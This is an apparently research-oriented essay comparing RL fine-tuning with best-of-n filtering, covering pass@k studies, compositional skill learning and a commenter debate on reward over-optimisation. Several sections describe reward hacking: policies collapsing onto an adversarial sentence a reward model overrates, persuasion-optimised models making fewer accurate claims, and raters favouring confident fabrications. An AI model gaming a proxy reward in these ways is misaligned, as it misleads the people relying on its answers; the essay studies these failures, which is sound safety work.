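*Sparse but Critical* reports that RL changes only a small share of token positions. In text that RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B wrote for AIME 2024, more than 83% of positions hardly changed under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. The paper measures change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is based on how far two distributions lie from their average. It can't exceed 0.69 nats, even when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. KL divergence can be infinite in that case, which the paper gives as one reason for its choice, since it compares distributions after top-p.

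At the positions that did change, RL mostly moved probability among tokens that were already leading candidates and rarely brought in new ones. These few changes had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers replaced a small share of tokens with the RL-trained model's choices while the base model wrote, accuracy rose towards the RL-trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL-trained model's text brought accuracy back down.

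At the level of individual tokens, this is strong evidence that RL only reweights what the base model would do anyway. It is weaker evidence about whole answers, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If a solution depends on five choices that the base model makes 10% of the time each, it turns up about once in 100,000 attempts. With twenty such choices, it turns up about once in 10^20, which is too rare to find with any sampling budget, even though every token in it was a leading candidate.

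Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, asked where in an answer RL loses solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them a model finds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and drew 320 answers to each of 150 new problems:

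| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Whether RL increased or reduced the number of problems the model could solve here depends on which earlier model is the baseline. In 256 attempts, the final model solves more problems than the untrained one but far fewer than the model at step 50. The early rise may mostly reflect format, since fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs were in a valid form. The later fall is harder to dismiss, because it persisted when Zhou and Li changed the temperature, the top-p threshold and the length limit, and it also appeared in a separate series of models trained with GRPO.

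Researchers grouped solutions by their opening (the first number and the first operation, such as "4 ×"). Between the early and late PPO models, the surprisal of valid solutions rose by 4.50 nats per token in the opening but by only 0.28 nats per token in the later steps. An increase of 4.50 nats makes a token about 90 times less probable, and top-p sampling at 0.9, the setting used here, can easily reduce that probability to exactly zero.

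Zhou and Li then supplied the opening of each solution and had the model write the rest. For one group of solutions, this raised the late model's success rate from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same kind of help, the early model had reached only 11.3%. So RL had made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them. A pass@k curve combines the two effects, so such a solution would appear lost.

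Blending some of the late model's layers with their weights from step 50 recovered part of the loss, raising the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that RL-trained models could handle versions of the same puzzle with more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with a structure absent from training. A model's skill at a task can therefore extend to new cases even as the variety of its solutions shrinks.

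### Tests that start from no observed success

Standard benchmarks make it hard to tell whether RL taught a model something, because nobody knows exactly what the base model had already learned. Sun and colleagues wrote a set of puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which factories sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming notation for the solutions, so it could not have appeared in any model's training data. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept any tape that contains a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

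RL with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because no rollout passed every test case. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They continued training from there with the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

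Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a fully correct program about once every 13 steps. That was apparently enough for learning to start. Partial credit played the same role as the fraction reward in the example with 20 b's.

The experiment doesn't show how likely the model was to succeed before training. If it failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,300, an improbability of 8.4 nats. The rate could have been just below that, in which case best-of-n would also have worked with more samples, or it could have been 10^-13 or less. Computing the probability that the base model assigns to the trained model's programs would help to settle this.

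Partial credit was not enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the share of test cases passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. For the pattern puzzles, whether a curriculum worked depended on the kind of intermediate task. Practice on a different sort of pattern matching led to near-complete success, while equally difficult practice on treating colours as binary digits did not help. In a graph-search task described in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), mixing easier searches into the training data was enough for the model to solve hard ones that the base model could not.

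Other experiments give the model all the parts of a solution but not the combination. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models to apply single functions to strings of text, then used RL on tasks that apply one function to the result of another. The models learned to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can teach new skills by composing old ones.

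*Select and Improve* (2026) later failed to reproduce the effect on a different task. It used chains of arithmetic problems over a finite field, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When the supervised data included chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. RL brought no improvement when the data included only single problems, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

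Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, may have found the reason. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. The models did each operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems that combined them, none succeeded even once. Qu then trained all three with the same all-or-nothing reward, and repeated the experiment with models that had first seen 100 worked examples of combinations. The table gives pass@1, averaged over three RL runs:

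| Model | No worked combinations, before → after RL | 100 worked combinations, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 5% → 31% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 48% | 55% → 98% |

Qu went back to the training problems and found that Gemma, which seemed to have learned from nothing, had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts at each before RL began. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, a surprisal of about 10 nats. Gemma could therefore score zero on the test problems and still have a success rate that RL could use. The same experimental design can produce a dramatic result or none, depending on a few rare successes that an ordinary evaluation would miss. This could explain why Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* disagree.

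Worked examples help for the same reason. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Here too, most of the gain came from supervised training, with a warm-up on combinations of functions reaching about 40%. RL then raised that to about 50% with half the token budget.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) combines this design with pass@k curves. RL's lead persisted up to k = 512 for models that had first learned the separate skills, but the curves met by k = 32 for models that hadn't. The paper concludes that RL created a mechanism that was functionally absent before. A lead at 512 attempts is good evidence that RL greatly extended what the model can solve in practice. But a model with a success rate as high as 0.6% on a question can still fail it 512 times in a row, so the lead is only weak evidence that the mechanism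 was absent before.

RL on separate skills often doesn't teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while RL on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematics, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after RL but still failed most problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues had better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on single features such as gravity or a moving box, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 60–70% of the problems in several unseen combinations, up from almost none. They think skills are easier to combine in code because a program can include both pieces.

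*OMEGA* and Sun and colleagues both report little success on problems that required a new kind of strategy. In the bouncing-ball test, these included problems where the ball's path repeats exactly, and the trained model solved almost none of them. But it had not trained on such problems, so this result measures how far its skills transferred. RL that rewarded the model for solving them might have done better.

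## Whether the difference makes filtering safer than RL

The zero-probability claim was Chan's guess at why someone might trust filtering more than RL. davidad's own argument for that view, in the comments on Buck's post, doesn't mention probabilities of zero. It has four steps:

1. Human raters make systematic errors. For example, they prefer an impressive but made-up answer to "I don't know".
2. A model trained to predict text picks up some of the correlations in internet text between what raters look for (such as seeming well reasoned) and what they actually want (such as being coherent and consistent with other information).
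3. RL pushes the model to break these correlations, because only what raters look for earns a reward.
4. Filtering happens after the model has written its answers, so it preserves the correlations. An answer that passes the filter is therefore more likely to have the qualities that raters wanted.

Buck accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the other two.

### What filtering preserves

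Step 4 is correct in the sense that best-of-n doesn't change the proportions among answers with the same score. It multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's score. If 70% of the base model's answers that score 9 out of 10 are true, 70% of the 9s that best-of-n returns are also true.

Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty does the same thing, since the factor exp(r/β)/Z in its ideal policy also depends only on the score. The two methods can still return different mixtures of scores, so Buck claimed only that which one does worse depends on the joint distribution of scores and true quality, and that there is no reason to expect in advance that it will be RL, not that the methods are equivalent.

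davidad objected that the penalty is a compromise. If it is weak, it protects nothing, and if it is strong, the model hardly responds to feedback. Training might also collapse onto a few answers before the penalty has any effect. Chan answered that a developer can raise the penalty, and that filtering involves the same compromise, since someone has to decide how high a score to demand.

Jenner pointed out that strong filtering can also destroy correlations. Suppose 70% of answers rated 9 are true but only 20% of those rated 10, because raters feel surest about simple answers and the simplest answers tend to be false. Best-of-n preserves both percentages, but as n grows it returns more 10s and therefore fewer true answers. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only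 because nobody filters hard enough to match the ratings of a fine-tuned model.

davidad replied that some answers are probably both as useful and as highly approved as possible, so strong selection need not sacrifice usefulness. But davidad also expected some maximally approved answers to be useless. A filter draws from both groups in proportion to their base probabilities, so it isn't enough that good answers exist. They also have to be common among the top scores.

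### Two ways to raise the same score

Jenner's main worry was that RL and filtering could reach the same score in different ways. In a simple example of filtering, the score X and the true quality Y are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Drawing 1,000 pairs and keeping the one with the highest X raises the average X from 0 to about 3.24 and the average Y from 0 to about 1.62.

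We could instead change the distribution so that a typical draw has an X of 3.24. If we move only the mean of X, the average Y stays at 0. If we also move the mean of Y by half as much, in line with the correlation, the average Y is again 1.62.

A KL penalty distinguishes between these two changes. For normal distributions, moving X alone by m costs m²/(2(1 − ρ²)) nats, where ρ is the correlation, and moving both in proportion costs m²/2. Here that is 7.0 nats against 5.3, so a policy that wants a high X at the lowest KL cost moves Y too. (Best-of-1,000 costs 5.9.)

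Without a penalty, the outcome depends on the training method. If the means of X and Y are separate parameters, plain gradient ascent on X moves only the mean of X. If the method instead takes whichever step raises X most for a given amount of KL, it moves both means, even though the reward doesn't depend on Y.

### Marks's three submodules

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example in which RL does much worse. A model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. They produce normally distributed outputs a, b and c, with means μA, μB and μC. The model combines them using weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1:

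truth T = αa + βb

persuasiveness P = αa + γc

Raters can measure only P. Because a contributes to both scores, they are positively correlated, and the expected truth of an output with persuasiveness p is

E[T | P = p] = αμA + βμB + (p − αμA − γμC) / (1 + (γσC / ασA)²)

where σA and σC are the standard deviations of a and c. Truth rises in a straight line as the filter demands more persuasiveness. RL instead changes the weights. Average persuasiveness is αμA + γμC, so RL gives all the weight to whichever of A and C is more persuasive.

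The table shows average truth when the weights start out equal, μB is 1 and all standard deviations are 1. In both cases, the base model's average persuasiveness is 1, and filtering and RL both raise it to 2.

| | C is more persuasive (μA = 1, μC = 2) | A is more persuasive (μA = 2, μC = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.67 | 1 |
| Filtering | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| RL | 0 | 2 |

When C is more persuasive, RL eliminates truthfulness while filtering increases it, but when A is more persuasive, RL produces more truthfulness than filtering. Marks concluded that RL strengthens whatever causes high scores, while filtering responds only to what correlates with them.

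Best-of-36 filtering is enough here, but the number of samples needed grows roughly like exp(μC²), as Marks noted. If μC were 5.7 instead of 2, only about one draw in 10^13 would be as persuasive as the RL policy's average output. Such a draw would be an extreme outlier for the base model but ordinary for the RL policy. In the thread, Rohin Shah similarly expected filtering to have worse problems with extreme outputs than RL, because filtering can reach high scores only by sampling such outputs.

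Paul Christiano objected that the example assumes its conclusion. Because the weights must add up to 1, the model can't become more persuasive and more truthful in all the ways that filtering can, so fine-tuning has to trade one against the other. Christiano added that with a KL penalty, only a limit on what the model can represent could produce such a mismatch, and that without the penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent.

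Marks answered that the restriction on the sum is not crucial, because even with arbitrary weights a model of this form could never reproduce the filtered distribution, and real networks might not be able to either. But Marks was unsure how much a real model's abilities compete with each other, and the example's conclusion depends heavily on this. If each weight could vary freely between 0 and 1, RL would raise both α and γ to 1, and average truth in the first case in the table would rise from 0.67 to at least 1.

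Marks also doubted that the example explains the failures people see in practice. In the example, more filtering always produces more truthful answers, whereas real best-of-n sampling can make answers worse.

### One adversarial sentence in a million

Chan's example shows how filtering and RL can differ even when both only reweight the base model's outputs. A model can produce a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100. It can also produce one adversarial sentence, which is as likely as each ordinary one but which the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000.

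If we keep only sentences with a reward above 99, about 10,000 ordinary ones remain, and the adversarial one comes up once in 10,000 draws. With a KL penalty, its huge reward goes into an exponential:

| Method | Average reward of ordinary sentences | Chance of the adversarial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 99.99 | 1% |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | nearly 100 | 63% |
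| KL-penalised optimum, β = 10,000 | 50.1 | 2% |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 5,000 | 50.2 | 99.8% |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 1, rewards capped at 100 | 99 | 0.01% |

No setting of the penalty works without a cap on the reward. If the penalty is weak enough to improve the ordinary sentences noticeably, the policy produces almost nothing but the adversarial sentence. Capping the reward at 100 makes RL as safe as best-of-100.

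The difference arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while RL also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can be worse for RL than a less accurate one. One likely reason is that RL learns slowly when the scores are close together, which Razin and colleagues showed in their work on vanishing gradients.

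Best-of-n is safe in this example only while n is small. It returns the adversarial sentence whenever that sentence is among the n samples, which is practically certain with Chan's e^30 (about 10^13) samples. This is why Chan says that best-of-e^30 "is not clearly safe either".

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a more general version of the problem, in which the score is true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL. These policies get their high scores by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors, and their true quality is no better than the base model's.

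Filtering has this problem too. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a heavy enough tail, continually raising the score threshold brings average quality back to where it started. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, both filtering and KL-penalised RL can raise quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They searched for adversarial text against one of them, Starling 7B. The best text they found scored 2.24, while ordinary text averaged 0.33. Its log-probability was about -1,340 nats under the chat model they used as a base. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the base model and gain about 0.02 in average reward. So Chan's adversarial sentence may be rare in practice, although the search covered only one reward model and reward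 models' errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Comparisons at equal scores

Experiments on over-optimisation usually treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true quality, and optimise against a smaller proxy model trained on the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues used this design to compare best-of-n with policies trained by RL. Buck noted in the thread that gold scores depended on proxy scores in much the same way for both methods, even though RL moved further from the base model. davidad was not persuaded, because such a gold model represents a rater clicking to approve an answer. davidad's concern was the gap between that approval and what a group of researchers would conclude after unlimited time to examine the answer.

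Later work has mostly compared best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalised policy, which researchers can approximate by reweighting stored answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) did this with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. It trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and measured the highest gold score that each method reached before over-optimisation set in. For both methods, this peak grew like the square root of log M. The fit was almost equally good for best-of-n and the reweighted policy, with R² of 0.992 and 0.991 respectively for proxies of 0.6 billion parameters, 0.989 for both at 1.7 billion, and 0.972 and 0.970 at 4 billion.

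Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to any method. In their model, the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at a divergence of K nats then improves on the base model by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support only about 13 nats of useful optimisation, and 30 nats would take about 5 × 10^12 comparisons. Real reward models can probably go further, because they generalise to answers that no one compared, which this model rules out. Still, the limit is a reason to doubt that 30 nats of selection would be safe with either method.

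Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs, and the proxy overrates the two rarest. As optimisation increases, true reward under the ideal KL-penalised policy peaks at 0.666, and under best-of-n at 0.680, before both fall. If we match the proxy scores, the two methods are almost indistinguishable:

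| Proxy score | Best-of-n, true reward | KL-penalised optimum, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.806 | 0.674 (n = 10) | 0.664 |
| 0.923 | 0.395 (n = 51) | 0.398 |

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that the two methods can be similarly close. They replace each proxy score with its percentile among the base model's answers, which would also remove the enormous reward in Chan's example. A version of best-of-n that picks n at random can then match the average score of the KL-penalised optimum while diverging from the base model by at most 0.007 nats more.

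These comparisons support Buck's reply, but they can't test davidad's third step. The "RL" policy in each is a reweighting of the base model's answers, so no training changes a network's shared weights. Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies to future work.

There is better evidence that filtering is not inherently safe. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, with 12,600 answers per prompt, best-of-n alone often made true reward rise and then fall as n grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing less greedily among the candidates helps somewhat. When Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of answers, a tuned random choice that favoured high scores earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward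 Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that choosing less greedily helped only modestly.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, come closest to testing davidad's fourth step on people. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the one it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn of a political conversation. With two Llama models, even this light filtering, at less than 2 nats per reply, increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

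The same researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had post-trained differently. The newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. It lost much more accuracy per point of persuasion, as davidad's third step would predict. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed, and it may not have been RL for persuasion. Training on persuasive conversations doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion hardly changed.

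### Where an exact zero would matter

Of these arguments, only Chan's reconstruction requires the base model to give some text a probability of exactly zero. Suppose approval and truth always went together, so that the base model gave zero probability to every falsehood that raters would approve. Filtering could then never return such a falsehood, however large n was, but RL might learn to produce one.

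In a softmax model, the approved falsehoods have some small total probability instead. If that probability is e^-30, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in ten billion uses. This protection weakens gradually as n grows and is gone at n = e^30.

Chan mentioned a related result about quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base model's outputs. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/t does at most t times as much harm on average as the base model, however harm is measured. The ideal KL-penalised policy has a similar guarantee, with e^(1/β) in place of t when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A network actually trained with RL has no such guarantee, and could make a falsehood of probability e^-30 its usual answer. Filtering at small n therefore has an advantage because it limits large shifts in probability, even if the base model gives no text zero probability.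 Chan's adversarial sentence also involves a large shift, from one in a million to near certainty.

The examples from Jenner and Marks depend on how training changes the parameters. In Jenner's example, every pair of values remains possible, and the harmful change diverges from the base model by only about one nat more than best-of-1,000 does. Marks's example does contain a zero, because a policy that uses only C has a truth score of exactly 0 every time, which almost never happens in the base model. The example doesn't need that zero, though. If RL stopped at weights of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, average truth would be 0.02 and the divergence would be a finite 10 nats.

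davidad's first step concerns answers that are not rare at all, since language models often make things up. If 5% of a base model's answers are confident falsehoods, and raters like these best, best-of-20 will return one 64% of the time.
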